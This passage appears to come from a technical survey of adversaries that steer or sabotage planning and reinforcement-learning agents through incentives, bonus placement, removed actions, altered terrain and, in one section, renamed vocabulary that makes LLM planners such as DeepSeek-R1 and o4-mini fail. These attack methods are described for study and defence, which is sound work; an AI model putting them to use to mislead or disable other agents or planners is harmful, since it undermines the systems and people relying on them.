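Finding the exact centroid is intractable in general, but the average of a random sample from the region gives a similar guarantee with high probability. Even this is slow for large problems, because its running time grows with the sixth power of the number of states. Zhang and Parkes therefore also propose using a linear program to find a guess far from the edges of the region and an incentive that would work by a wide margin. In a simulation, an advertiser used this method to get a publisher to arrange a website's links in a particular way. The method took about ten rounds on average for problems with up to 100 states.

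*Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) extends the method to an adversary that sees only part of the agent's behaviour, and to targets that specify only some of the agent's actions.

### Aiming for the best affordable policy

Zhang and Parkes's paper on value-based policy teaching considers an adversary that wants the best outcome its budget allows, whichever policy produces it, just as parents who want their child home may not care which route the child takes. Choosing the best incentives is NP-hard even if the adversary knows the agent's reward. For example, suppose each of several tasks takes the agent some effort and benefits the adversary by some amount. Choosing which tasks to pay for is then the knapsack problem, a classic hard problem.

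The search for the agent's reward also has to continue after an incentive works, because another incentive within the budget might induce a better policy. It stops when no reward function consistent with the agent's behaviour would allow a significant improvement.

Zhang and Parkes tested this on small grids where a child walks home from school and likes to stop at the park. The parents could offer enough incentive to bring the child home after a visit to the park, but rarely enough to make the child skip the park. The best of four ways of choosing guesses about the child's reward took fewer than seven rounds on average, and all four averaged fewer than 15 on the larger grids. The main limit was computation, since each optimization took about 20 seconds with 16 states and four to seven minutes with 20.

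Zhang, Chen and Parkes, in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, apply the same idea to other changes to the environment, such as rearranging a website to encourage users to contribute. Their algorithm adds a second level of halving, which tests whether an outcome halfway between the best so far and the best conceivable is achievable, then raises or lowers the target accordingly.

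### When learning costs more than it saves

The number of rounds doesn't measure how much the adversary loses in each one. Suppose the adversary in the one-choice example loses 10 whenever the agent chooses A. After four offers, it knows that 5.5 works and that the gap is between 5 and 5.5. If all values in this range are equally likely, an offer of 5.25 has an even chance of saving 0.25 in every remaining round and an even chance of losing an extra 4.5 once. This fifth offer is therefore worth making only if more than 18 rounds remain.

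Reddi and Brunskill study this trade-off in *Incentive Decision Processes* (2012). In one of their examples, a landlord pays for a tenant's heating and offers the tenant money to lower the thermostat. The landlord does not know the smallest payment the tenant would accept, and wants to minimize the total cost over a given number of offers.

With one alternative setting and K possible payments, the landlord only needs to track the lowest and highest payments that might be the tenant's minimum. There are at most about K² such pairs, so the landlord can treat them as the states of a small MDP and compute the best plan exactly. In some optimal plan, the landlord does all the experimenting first and then repeats a single offer.

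With N alternative settings, the number of states can grow as K^(2N). Reddi and Brunskill reduce it to about N²K³ by considering only plans that settle the tenant's minimum for one setting before going on to the next. They compared this approximation with two simpler strategies in simulations with three alternatives and five payment levels:

- A greedy strategy, which minimizes the expected cost of the current round, was close to optimal when there were few rounds but much worse when there were many.
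- A strategy that first finds every minimum by a method like halving did badly when there were few rounds and better when there were more.
- The approximation was indistinguishable from the optimal plan at every length tested.

The conditions were favourable, because the simulated agents' preferences came from the same probability distribution that the plans assumed.

In *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards*, Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) consider an adversary that must learn its own reward for each action as well as the agent's. For example, a health provider may pay patients to take their statins regularly. It can see how often they take them, but not how they weigh the benefits against the side effects. In each round, the adversary offers a payment for each action, and the agent picks the action whose private reward plus payment is highest.

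The adversary's estimate can be any set of reward differences consistent with all the agent's past choices. In most rounds, the adversary pays for the action that seems most profitable and adds a safety margin to the payment in case its estimate is wrong. In the other rounds, it offers random payments to learn more.

Dogan and colleagues give a regret bound of order √(T log T) over T rounds, where regret is the adversary's total shortfall compared with one that knew all the average rewards. However, the algorithm appears to explore too rarely to achieve this. It explores by offering random payments, which it does in round t with probability m/t, where m is a constant of at least 4. If m is 4, it explores in only about 30 of the first 10,000 rounds. The safety margin then shrinks so slowly that the total spent on it grows almost in proportion to T. If the algorithm instead explored with probability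 t^(−1/3), the same error bounds would give regret that grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average loss per round would still approach zero.

The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the number of actions, because a random offer isolates two actions for comparison only if the payments for all the others happen to be low. The analysis also assumes that the agent chooses according to its true rewards, although an agent that knows how the adversary sets payments can earn more by pretending to have different ones.

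### Incentives that reveal the agent's type

Sometimes the adversary knows what types of agent it might face but not which one is present. Suppose the preference gap in the one-choice example is either 2 or 6. An offer of 1 doesn't distinguish the two types because both respond to it the same way, and the same is true of an offer of 7. A single offer of 4 identifies the type because the two respond to it differently.

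Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inference via Incentive Design*, search for incentives that separate types in this way in an MDP. The adversary offers extra rewards for certain actions in certain states, and each type plans its best response. The adversary then gets partial information about the agent's path from imperfect sensors. It chooses the incentives to minimize its remaining uncertainty about the type, measured by entropy, plus a penalty for the size of the incentives. The agents' policies are slightly random and change smoothly with the incentives, so the adversary can improve the incentives by gradient descent.

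The main test used a 10 × 10 grid with 20 obstacles, 12 flags and 12 sensors. Each sensor had a 5 per cent chance of missing an agent within its range. The five types of agent were equally common and differed in how often they slipped sideways, how much they valued red and yellow flags, and how large a penalty they received for each step. The adversary could add incentives in 20 randomly chosen states.

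| Measure | No incentives | Optimized incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining uncertainty (maximum 2.32 bits) | 2.05 bits | 0.87 bits |
| Types identified correctly | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Total of all incentives on offer | 0 | 5.26 |

Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Without incentives, three of the types left such similar traces that the adversary tended to classify them all as the same type. The accuracy figures probably understate what the adversary could achieve, because Wei and colleagues drew each prediction at random from the estimated probabilities instead of choosing the most likely type.

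In a simpler test, the adversary saw everything on an 8 × 8 grid, and the two types differed only in how much they valued the goal. Larger incentive budgets made the two types' behaviour more distinct, but with diminishing returns.

The method requires much more prior knowledge than policy teaching. The adversary must have a complete model of each type, including its rewards, and the method would still assign one of these types to an agent that matches none of them.

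### When the agent changes every round

An adversary may instead face a different agent each time, as when a website serves a stream of visitors. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harder this can be. In each round, the adversary commits to a mixed strategy, meaning a probability for each of its own actions. The agent's type is then drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution, and the agent makes its best response. The adversary influences the agent through this commitment, which changes how much each response is worth, rather than through payments. The adversary does not know any type's payoffs.

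If the adversary sees only the agent's action, no algorithm can guarantee low regret. Suppose each payoff takes L bits to write down. For any algorithm, there is a game with only a few actions and types in which the regret after about 2^(2L) rounds is also of order 2^(2L), so the adversary is still losing a fixed amount per round on average. With 32-bit payoffs, 2^(2L) is about 18 billion billion rounds.

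The proof uses a large family of games. In each game, the adversary gains something only if its mixed strategy falls within a tiny region, which is in a different place in each game. Outside these regions, the adversary sees the same responses in every game, so it may have to try an exponential number of regions one by one. The theorem does not rule out success in a particular game after exponentially many rounds.

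A mixture of types can hide the information that would guide a search. Suppose two types are equally common. On one side of a boundary, the first type plays X and the second plays Y, and on the other side they swap. An adversary that sees only actions observes half X and half Y on both sides, so it cannot detect the boundary.

The halving example avoids both difficulties. It has a single agent whose gap never changes, so a refusal of 4 permanently rules out every gap below 4. If a new agent arrived each time, the adversary could conclude nothing certain about the next one from a refusal. The adversary also learns from each answer whether to raise or lower its offer, which it can't learn from a failed attempt in the hard games. Halving therefore needs only about L offers to find a gap to L bits of precision.

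Changing agents alone would not make the one-choice problem impossible. The adversary could test 33 offers from 0 to 8 in steps of 0.25 and record how often agents accept each one. Since a higher offer never lowers the acceptance rate, the best of the 33 is at most 0.25 per round worse than the best fixed offer. The impossibility result therefore depends on both the game's structure and the changing agent types.

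The result changes if the adversary learns the agent's type after each round. Bollini and colleagues give an algorithm for this case whose regret grows roughly as √T. It works in stages, each with an error tolerance ε that is half the previous one. In each stage, the adversary estimates how common each type is, learns how the common ones respond, and discards strategies that are clearly worse than the best. A stage takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds and loses about ε per round, or 1/ε in total. The last stage loses the most, and since 1/ε² is then about T, the total loss is about √T.

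The algorithm is practical only if the adversary has few actions, because regret can grow exponentially with the number of these actions even against a single type. It also needs a reliable source of information about types. Wei and colleagues' method could not provide this information here, because it infers types from behaviour using payoffs that this adversary does not know.

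## Uncertainty about how the agent will respond

An adversary that knows the environment exactly and has a good estimate of the agent's reward can still fail, because the agent's best response can change abruptly. The warehouse cart, for example, ignores a bonus of 2.99 for the ramp but takes the ramp for a bonus of 3.01. Near such a threshold, a tiny mistake about the agent can deprive the adversary of everything it hoped to gain. An adversary that tries to keep its bonuses small will end up near a threshold, since the smallest bonus with any chance of working is the one that produces a tie.

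### A tie that decides everything

Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem on a 4 × 4 grid. The agent starts at the left edge and has four moves. It can take a lower route to a goal with a reward of 3 or an upper route to a goal with a reward of 2. Rewards are not discounted, and reaching either goal ends the task. The adversary can place a bonus of up to 1 in one cell on the upper route. The adversary gains 1 if the agent passes through that cell and nothing otherwise.

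With a bonus below 1, the upper route yields less than 3 and the agent takes the lower one. With a bonus of exactly 1, both routes yield 3, and the adversary gets 1 if the agent chooses the upper route and 0 otherwise. Wu and colleagues call the adversary's payoff the optimistic value if the agent breaks ties in the adversary's favour, and the pessimistic value if it breaks them against the adversary. Here the best optimistic value is 1 and the best pessimistic value is 0, because the adversary cannot offer a bonus above 1.

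Methods for designing rewards usually maximize the optimistic value, as Ma and colleagues did when they placed decoys in a computer network. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends this approach to several independent agents and leaves the pessimistic case to future work. The pessimistic case is difficult partly because it may have no best solution. For example, an adversary that could offer a bonus of more than 1 but wanted to keep it as small as possible would look for the smallest bonus above 1, which doesn't exist.

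A traditional remedy is to adjust the bonus slightly so that the agent has only one best response. On this grid, the budget rules out a larger bonus, and with a smaller one, the agent takes the lower route. In Wu and colleagues' second example, the remedy fails for another reason. Removing an obstacle from the grid opens a second path along each route. The two upper paths both cross the bonus cell and end at the same goal, so they give the agent the same reward whatever the bonus is. The two lower paths also always give equal rewards, so no bonus can make the best response unique.

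These new ties are harmless, however, because the adversary gains 1 from either upper path. The adversary needs a bonus under which all of the agent's best responses, however many there are, are equally good for the adversary.

### Leaving room for error

If the adversary can place bonuses in K states, each allocation is a point in K-dimensional space. Wu and colleagues define the allocation region of a policy as the set of allocations under which that policy is a best response. On the first grid, the region of the upper route contains every bonus of at least 1, and the region of the lower route contains every bonus of at most 1. The two regions share only the bonus of exactly 1, so this is the only allocation at which the optimistic adversary relies on the agent to break a tie in its favor.

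An interior-point allocation lies inside a region instead of on its edge. Its margin is the largest number c such that the policy remains a best response after any changes to the bonuses that total at most c. If the budget on the first grid were 1.5, the adversary could place all of it on the upper route and have a margin of 0.5. Wu and colleagues recommend an interior-point allocation for a policy that achieves the best optimistic value, and they prove that it protects the adversary against three kinds of error.

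The adversary gets its best optimistic value however the agent breaks ties. Suppose an allocation lies inside the region of policy A, but policy B is also a best response and is worse for the adversary. The adversary gains 1 for each visit to a bonus state, so A must visit those states more often than B. If the adversary lowers every bonus by the same tiny amount, A's reward falls by more than B's, and A stops being a best response. The allocation was therefore on the edge of A's region, which contradicts the assumption.

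**Misperceived rewards.** The adversary still gets its full payoff if the bonuses the agent perceives differ from the real ones by less than c in total. The warehouse cart exceeded this limit because it registered only 70 per cent of a bonus of 4, an error of 1.2, and c was 1.

**Bounded rationality.** Suppose the agent maximizes its reward plus τ times the entropy, or randomness, of its choices. With τ = 0 it is an exact planner, and with a very large τ it acts almost at random. The adversary's payoff is then at least

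[1 − 2τ ln|A| / (b(1 − γ))] × its best payoff,

where |A| is the number of actions and b is the difference in reward between the agent's best policy and its best deterministic policy that is not a best response. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the adversary keeps at least 94 per cent of its best payoff if τ is 0.001 and at least 45 per cent if τ is 0.01. At τ = 0.02 the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

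The bound follows from how much reward the agent will give up for the sake of randomness. The discounted entropy of its choices adds up to at most ln|A|/(1 − γ), so it gives up at most τ times that. Every unit of probability that it shifts to inferior policies costs it at least b, which limits how much it can shift. (This argument gives a bound without the factor of 2, so the published formula is more cautious than it needs to be.)

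The formula requires a discount factor below 1, so it does not apply to the 4 × 4 grid. Wu and colleagues also consider an agent that may choose any policy within δ of the best, including the one worst for the adversary. The adversary then keeps at least a share 1 − δ/b of its best payoff. With a bonus of 1.5 on the first grid, the upper route gives the agent 3.5 and the lower one 3. An agent that tolerates a loss of 0.1 could take the lower route one time in five. The adversary would then get 0.8, which equals the bound.

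All three guarantees assume that the adversary profits when the agent visits the same states where the adversary places bonuses. In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, the adversary wants the agent to cross one cell but can place a bonus only in a different cell, where the task ends. One path to the bonus crosses the desired cell and another avoids it. Every positive bonus is an interior point, but the adversary may get nothing because the agent can take the path that avoids the desired cell. To be safe, the adversary needs a margin against changes to every reward in the MDP, not just the bonuses. Wu and colleagues do not have a complete test for when such a margin is possible.

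### When a safe allocation exists and how to find one

For an adversary that profits from the bonus states, an optimal interior-point allocation exists if and only if the adversary can achieve its best optimistic value without spending its whole budget. On the first grid, such an allocation exists with a budget of 1.01 but not with a budget of 1. Wu and colleagues also prove that if any allocation guarantees the best optimistic value regardless of how the agent breaks ties, then an interior-point allocation exists. An adversary that needs its whole budget to achieve that value must therefore raise its budget, accept a lower payoff or risk the agent breaking ties against it.

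Checking every policy to find a safe allocation is infeasible, since a 6 × 6 grid with four actions has about 5 × 10^21 deterministic policies. Picking any policy that achieves the best value is also unreliable, because the region of allocations that make it a best response may have no interior. Suppose two routes both cross a bonus cell, and one action sends the agent down either route at random. Taking that action is a best response only if the two routes are worth exactly the same to the agent, so its region is a line, and an error to either side makes the action suboptimal. Going straight to one of the routes gives the adversary the same payoff and has a region with an interior.

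Wu and colleagues instead use a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which everything is linear but some variables must be whole numbers. It has two stages:

1. Find the adversary's best optimistic value. The program chooses the bonuses and the agent's occupancy measure together. For each action in each state, a variable equal to 0 or 1 enforces a simple rule: either the agent never takes the action there, or no other action is better.
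2. Among all allocations that achieve this value, find the one with the largest margin c. The same occupancy measure must remain a best response when any single bonus rises or falls by c. Because allocation regions are convex, these 2K checks cover every combination of changes that totals at most c.

Wu and colleagues solved the second stage in 10 to 20 rounds, each of which halved the range of possible margins. On a laptop, each round took 0.2 to 354 seconds for a 6 × 6 grid and 1.9 to 85 seconds for a 10 × 10 grid. The smaller grid probably happened to be a harder case.

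### Tests on a network defender

This work was motivated by the case of a defender who, as in Ma and colleagues' study, uses decoys to mislead a network intruder. An attacker who could plant attractive false targets for a company's own planning software would solve the same mathematical program.

Wu and colleagues tested their method on two grids and on an attack graph, a map of the steps by which an intruder can move through a network. Each real target was worth 1 to the intruder, and the defender could spread a total value of 4 over two or three decoys. The intruder's moves were unreliable. On the grids, for example, it went in its chosen direction 80 per cent of the time and slipped sideways otherwise. The defender's payoff reflected how likely the intruder was to end up at a decoy.

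The table compares an ordinary optimistic solution with the allocation that has the largest margin. Exact ties are hard to test numerically, so for the "near-ties" columns Wu and colleagues let the intruder choose the policy worst for the defender among those within a millionth of the best. The last two columns are for a slightly irrational intruder (τ = 0.01).

| Test | Best optimistic value | Near-ties: optimistic solution | Near-ties: largest margin | Irrational: optimistic solution | Irrational: largest margin |
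|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 grid | 0.433 | 0.396 | 0.432 | 0.335 | 0.429 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.495 | 0.484 | 0.489 |
| Attack graph | 0.655 | 0.248 | 0.655 | 0.446 | 0.655 |

The difference was largest on the attack graph. The optimistic solution placed 1.218 on one decoy and nothing on the other, and an unfavourable choice by the intruder cut the defender's payoff by more than half. The safer solution spent the full budget, 2.667 on one decoy and 1.333 on the other. On the 10 × 10 grid, the optimistic solution was almost as robust as the safer one, apparently by luck.

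Wu and colleagues report margins of 1.333 for the attack graph and only 0.087 and 0.061 for the grids, but they did not simulate an intruder that misperceives the bonuses. The bonuses on the 6 × 6 grid totalled nearly 4, so an intruder that perceived 97 per cent of each one would fall outside the guarantee. The method also helped little against very erratic behaviour. With τ = 0.1 on the 10 × 10 grid, the defender earned about 0.001 using the safer solution but could have earned 0.194 by knowing τ.

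### Getting the most from a limited budget

An adversary with a small budget may prefer to risk a tie. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. The adversary wants to maximize its own reward and can add bonuses to any actions, as long as the total on offer stays within a budget B. For instance, a navigation app might offer coupons to get drivers to use less familiar roads. Each bonus counts in full against the budget, even if the agent is unlikely to collect it.

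Finding the best bonuses is NP-hard because it contains the knapsack problem, as in Zhang and Parkes's problem of choosing which tasks to pay for. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that this is true even of a two-step task in which the agent lands at random in one of N states and then makes a single choice. Methods that improve the bonuses gradually are also of limited use, because two almost identical allocations can give the adversary very different payoffs. Ben-Porat and colleagues therefore look for approximate solutions in two kinds of MDP.

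The first kind is a tree, in which moves may have random outcomes but each state can be reached in only one way. Their algorithm, STAR, relies on the adversary being able to calculate the bonus for each switch of action separately. This is possible because the smallest bonus that makes the agent switch to a different action in a state is exactly the difference between the two action values. With this bonus, the state is worth as much to the agent as it was without any bonuses, so the agent's choices earlier in the tree don't change.

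STAR divides the budget into small units and works from the ends of the tree back to the start. For each state and each amount of budget, it tries every action and every way of dividing the remaining budget among the possible next states, then records the most the adversary can gain from that state onward. It achieves at least the best payoff possible with budget B while spending at most B(1 + α), where the adversary chooses α. The running time is proportional to |A| × |S| × k × (|S|/α)³, where k is the number of states that can follow each state. This is polynomial but slow, at about 3 trillion basic steps for 100 states, two actions, k = 2 and α = 0.05.

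STAR fails when different routes lead to the same state, because it might assign that state a different budget for each route. For MDPs in which routes can merge but every move has only one possible outcome, as in classical planning, Ben-Porat and colleagues offer a second algorithm, DFAR. It relies on the fact that the adversary can induce a plan if and only if the agent would lose at most B in reward by following it instead of its favourite plan.

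In one example, the agent's favourite plan is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the adversary. A second plan is worth 7 and 3.5 respectively, and a third is worth 6 and 5. The adversary can induce the second plan with a budget of 1 and the third with a budget of 2. With a budget of 0.99 it can induce neither, so spending it achieves nothing.

DFAR also works backwards. For each state, it keeps a list of the payoff pairs the two parties could get from there onward and deletes any pair that is worse for one party and no better for the other. At the start state, it picks the pair best for the adversary among those that pass the test. To keep the lists short, it rounds all rewards to multiples of a small number ε. If the rewards are already multiples of ε, the answer is exact. Otherwise, for plans of H steps, the adversary may have to spend Hε more than B and may lose up to Hε of its payoff.

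Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR on 10,000 random problems with five layers of ten states. Without bonuses, the adversary earned 2.5 on average, the expected total of five random rewards between 0 and 1. DFAR always did better than its guarantee and approached the true optimum as ε shrank. The two parties' rewards were independent, so the tests do not show how the algorithm performs when their interests conflict.

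The smallest bonuses that can induce the adversary's plan are also the most fragile, because they leave the agent indifferent between that plan and the one it would otherwise choose. The allocation therefore has a margin of zero. In the two-route example, a bonus of 0.8 for the short route makes both routes worth 1.8. Ben-Porat and colleagues state their guarantees for every best response, but with such bonuses the guarantees hold only if the agent breaks ties in the adversary's favour.

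One suggested way to break ties between policies works if no route returns to an earlier state and one of the tied policies is strictly the best for the adversary. The adversary adds a tiny bonus to each of that policy's actions, making each bonus larger than all the later ones combined, so the agent loses reward if it departs from the policy at any point. This requires a little spare budget, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' test. The margin is tiny, so an agent that slightly misperceives the bonuses may still choose another plan.

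### Accepting any policy that avoids forbidden actions

Sometimes the adversary only needs the agent to avoid certain actions, rather than follow a particular policy. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, call a policy admissible if it takes no forbidden action in any state it visits. The reward designer wants the agent to adopt an admissible policy that also does well on the original task, while changing the reward as little as possible. For example, the designer may want a robot to keep off the grass or away from a cliff edge.

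Banihashem and colleagues build in a safety margin by assuming that the agent may adopt any deterministic policy whose score is within ε of the best. They require all such policies to be admissible, and they judge the design by the one that performs worst on the original task.

Accepting more policies never raises the minimum cost, but it makes a minimum-cost solution much harder to find. With a single target policy, the designer knows which policy must outperform the others. If three actions are permitted in each of 20 states, there are about 3.5 billion candidate policies. Banihashem and colleagues prove that even finding a solution whose cost is within a factor of almost √(|S| × |A|) of the minimum is NP-hard.

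The problem is easy if the agent's actions do not affect which state comes next. The designer can then treat each state separately and should always favour the permitted action with the highest reward. Suppose that action has a reward of 4, a forbidden action has a reward of 6, and the designer needs a gap of 1. Banihashem and colleagues measure the size of the overall change as the square root of the sum of squared changes to each reward, so splitting the change between the two rewards makes it smaller. The best solution raises the permitted action's reward to 5.5 and lowers the forbidden action's to 4.5, an overall change of about 2.1. Lowering only the forbidden action's reward, as the penalty formula would, requires a change of 3.

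For other MDPs, they simplify the problem by choosing one admissible policy and making it the target. This costs at most (ε/μ) × √(|S| × |A|) more than the true optimum, where μ is the smallest non-zero occupancy that any deterministic policy gives to any state. The bound is loose if some policy visits a state only rarely. Their algorithm searches for a good target as follows:

1. Start with the admissible policy that does best on the original task, and estimate the cost of inducing it.
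2. Go through the states it visits, starting with those where its action gives up the most value compared with the optimal policy. In each, forbid the current action, find the best admissible policy that remains, and estimate its cost.
3. If the new policy gives a better balance of cost and performance, adopt it, keep the new restriction, and repeat step 2. Stop when no state offers an improvement.

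The search never does worse than its starting policy, but it may miss the best one. In three small environments, Banihashem and colleagues compared the search with two simpler methods. One always induces the best-performing admissible policy. The other chooses the admissible policy with the smallest worst-case loss of value across states. The table gives the cost of the reward changes minus the agent's score on the original task, so lower numbers are better.

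| Environment | Best-performing policy | Smallest single loss | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff edge | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Action that may be hacked | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

Near the cliff, the smallest-loss method produced an admissible but useless policy in which the agent moved back and forth between the start and the cell below it. The local search produced a longer, safe path to the goal. In the second environment, three goals were worth 50, 10 and 5, and the action leading to the first was forbidden because someone might tamper with it. The local search led the agent to the goal worth 5, because leading it to the one worth 10 would have required larger changes to the reward.

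## Exploiting the agent's reward by changing its planning problem

An adversary that cannot modify an agent's reward function may still be able to change what the agent must do to earn reward. If someone blocks the warehouse cart's corridor, the cart takes the ramp and earns 6 instead of 9, although its reward function is unchanged. For an exact planner, blocking an action has the same effect as giving it an unlimited penalty.

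### Removing actions

Vie and colleagues study an adversary that removes up to ten actions from a classical planning problem, which usually has thousands. The adversary aims to make a plan impossible or, failing that, to increase its cost, without steering the agent toward a target policy. It can act offline, before the agent plans, or online, while the agent carries out its plan and can still replan. The threat model has five levels of knowledge.

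| Adversary | When it removes actions | What it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Online | Goal, current state, search heuristic, agent's next state |
| Heuristic known | Online | Goal, current state, search heuristic |
| Black-box | Online | Goal, current state |
| Heuristic known | Offline | Goal, initial state, search heuristic |
| Black-box | Offline | Goal, initial state |

Even the black-box adversaries know the goal and the available actions, and lack only knowledge of the planner. They also do not always need access to the planner's files. Vie and colleagues mention the artist Simon Weckert, who carried 99 phones along an almost empty street. Mapping software registered the phones as a traffic jam and routed drivers elsewhere.

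The adversary can use brute force to find the single action whose removal does the most harm. It computes the agent's plan, then plans again without each action in that plan in turn. This takes 21 planner runs for a plan of 20 actions. The number of runs grows as p^k for k removals from a plan of p actions, so removing three actions from a 20-action plan could take about 8,000 runs.

Vie and colleagues prove that finding the best set of k removals is NP-hard. They start from the known NP-hard problem of choosing the k roads on a map whose closure most lengthens the shortest route between two towns. Any road map can be written as a planning problem in which a single fact gives the traveller's location and each road is an action, so a fast method for finding the best removals would also solve the road problem quickly. Planning problems are harder still in practice, because a short STRIPS description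 can describe an exponentially large map.

### Learning attacks from small problems

Vie and colleagues' "window heuristic" avoids the full search by reusing attacks that worked on small problems:

1. The adversary generates simple problems of the same kind as the target and finds the most harmful removal in each by brute force.
2. It saves a "window" around each of these removals. In a maze, the window is a 3 × 3 block of cells, with the new wall in the centre. In a STRIPS problem, it is a run of four states and the three actions that link them, the last of which is the one to remove.
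3. It merges windows that differ only by a rotation or by the names of the objects, and usually keeps only those that came up most often.
4. In the target problem, it either follows the agent online or runs a planner of its own to predict where the agent's search will go. Whenever it meets a situation that matches a window, it removes the corresponding action.

In the air cargo problem, for instance, one window shows a plane flying a loaded package to an airport and unloading it, and the adversary removes the unloading.

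The online tests used D* Lite, a route planner that revises its path when the map changes. The adversary learned its windows from 500 random 15 × 15 mazes with walls in about a quarter of the cells. It then added one or two walls while the agent was crossing a maze. An attack counted as a success if it lengthened the path or blocked it completely.

| What the adversary knew about the planner | Success with one wall | Success with two walls | Average extra steps (one wall, two walls) |
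|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic and next move | 66.9% | 82.7% | 2.5, 4.6 |
| Heuristic | 57.5% | 79.7% | 2.3, 4.4 |
| Neither | 60.4% | 82.8% | 2.5, 5.5 |

Knowing the agent's next move helped when the adversary had only one wall, but knowing the heuristic made little difference. An agent in a maze has at most four moves, so the adversary can usually guess the next one. Vie and colleagues also give slightly lower black-box figures, 56.5 and 79.0 per cent, which lead to the same conclusion. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of knowledge, because the black-box adversary used only its 45 most frequent windows and the other two used 231.

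### Attacks on competition problems

The offline tests used the Fast Downward planner, mainly on problems from international planning competitions. The black-box adversary ran a much simpler planner of its own. With up to four removals, it succeeded on 71 to 100 per cent of the problems in six of the seven domains. In some domains, removing three actions out of more than 500 made 70 per cent of the problems unsolvable. Two removals blocked every problem in a domain based on ground traffic at Munich airport, and one removal did the same in a factory-scheduling domain. Vie and colleagues did not test an offline adversary that knows the heuristic, so it is unclear how much that knowledge would help.

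The seventh domain, which involves processing data across a network of servers, was the most resistant. Vie and colleagues give success rates of both 42 and 58 per cent for four removals. They attribute the resistance to goals that split into independent parts. If a planner has two packages to deliver and the adversary disrupts one delivery, only that part of the plan needs to change.

The attack also sometimes helped the agent. On the server problems that remained solvable, removing four actions raised the average plan cost by 74, but removing six lowered it by 7. Removing actions can never lower the cost of an optimal plan, but Fast Downward, as configured here, does not guarantee an optimal plan. A removal can push its search into a region it had wrongly skipped. An adversary that does not know how good the agent's original plan was therefore risks improving it.

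### How many changes it takes to block a goal

The window heuristic shows what one adversary achieved, but it doesn't establish the fewest changes that would have been enough. *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) finds the fewest edits to the actions that prevent any plan from reaching an unwanted state, such as an application that is both approved and escalated for review. An adversary could run the same calculation to block a goal that the agent wants to reach.

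The only edits that need considering are adding a precondition to an action, removing a fact from those it makes true, and adding a fact to those it makes false. None of these can create a new plan. On many standard problems, such as block stacking, a single edit was enough to block every plan, because all the plans depended on the same fact. Removing an action does at least as much damage as editing it, so one well-chosen removal would also block every plan in these problems. Pozanco and colleagues also generated problems with several largely separate routes to the goal. Those with eight plans needed six edits, and the next larger set needed about 11.

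The exact methods often ran out of time or memory, but a crude method blocked all 90 test problems. It picks the goal fact that the fewest actions can bring about, then deletes that fact from the effects of those actions. On the generated problems, it used 48 per cent more edits than necessary. The NP-hardness of finding the smallest attack therefore gives a planner little protection, since an adequate attack is still easy to find.

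An adversary can also target the planner's computation. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), Vemprala and Kapoor found environment states that make optimization-based planners fail or take far too long.

### Changing only the names

Renaming an action from "pick up" to "umbrella" does not affect a classical planner, but it might affect a large language model. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) exploit this difference with an adversary that renames the actions, facts and objects in a planning task and changes nothing else. A symbolic solver confirms that each renamed task still has a solution.

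A small language model generates the names. It is trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded when a target model's plan fails and when the new names are far in meaning from the originals. The adversary therefore needs to query a planning model many times, but that model doesn't have to be the victim. Obadinma and Zhu trained the attack against DeepSeek-V3.2 and tested it on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. The table shows the percentage of correct plans when the models had to write a whole plan in one go.

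| Task | R1: original names | R1: random words | R1: attack | o4-mini: original names | o4-mini: random words | o4-mini: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key and unlock a door | 83 | 73 | 14 | 93 | 57 | 16 |
| Go to an object | 97 | 94 | 29 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| Stack blocks | 89 | 56 | 33 | 92 | 44 | 40 |

The attack did far more damage than random words in most cases, though not when o4-mini was stacking blocks. Giving the model a formal solver did not reliably help. In one system, where the model translates the task into an optimization problem and writes code to solve it, R1's success rate on the door task fell from 98 to 3 per cent. Acting one step at a time and observing the result helped more. R1 still reached the object in 92 per cent of cases, although its success rate on the door task fell to 53 per cent.

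R1 could usually work out what the strange names meant when asked, and it planned well once it had translated them back. Having the model rename everything sensibly before it plans may therefore be an easy defence. Both of the attacked models are from 2025, so newer ones may be less vulnerable.

### Changing the terrain or the wind

The MDP counterpart of removing an action is changing where it leads. An adversary can rarely set transition probabilities directly, but it may control a physical parameter that affects them. Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, study an adversary that can adjust such a parameter without knowing how it affects the transitions, what the rewards are or which algorithm the victim uses. The adversary sees the victim's states and actions, and has examples of the behaviour it wants.

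The attack alternates with the victim's training. After each block of training episodes, a neural network compresses the victim's recent path into a short list of numbers, z. To make z informative, Xu and colleagues train two further networks to predict the victim's next action and the environment's next state from it. A second learning algorithm then chooses how to change the parameter e, with the aim of minimizing

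(1 − ω) × [distance from z to the desired z] + ω × [distance from e to its original value].

The weight ω determines how much the adversary cares about keeping its changes small.

The first test used a grid of hilly terrain in which the relative height of two cells affects the chance of moving between them. The adversary changed the heights to make the victim walk along the border instead of taking the best path. Xu and colleagues measured the share of target states in which the victim took the desired action. The attack did about as well as an earlier one that used knowledge of the environment. After training against a Q-learner, the adversary also succeeded against SARSA within 500 episodes. Against a slower learner that updates only at the end of each episode, the share had reached 80 per cent by then.

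The changes to the terrain were large. Raising ω from 0 to 0.5 reduced them by about a quarter, but they still amounted to 40 per cent on Xu and colleagues' measure. The attack that changed the terrain less was also harder to learn, taking 800 rounds of practice compared with 300 at ω = 0.1.

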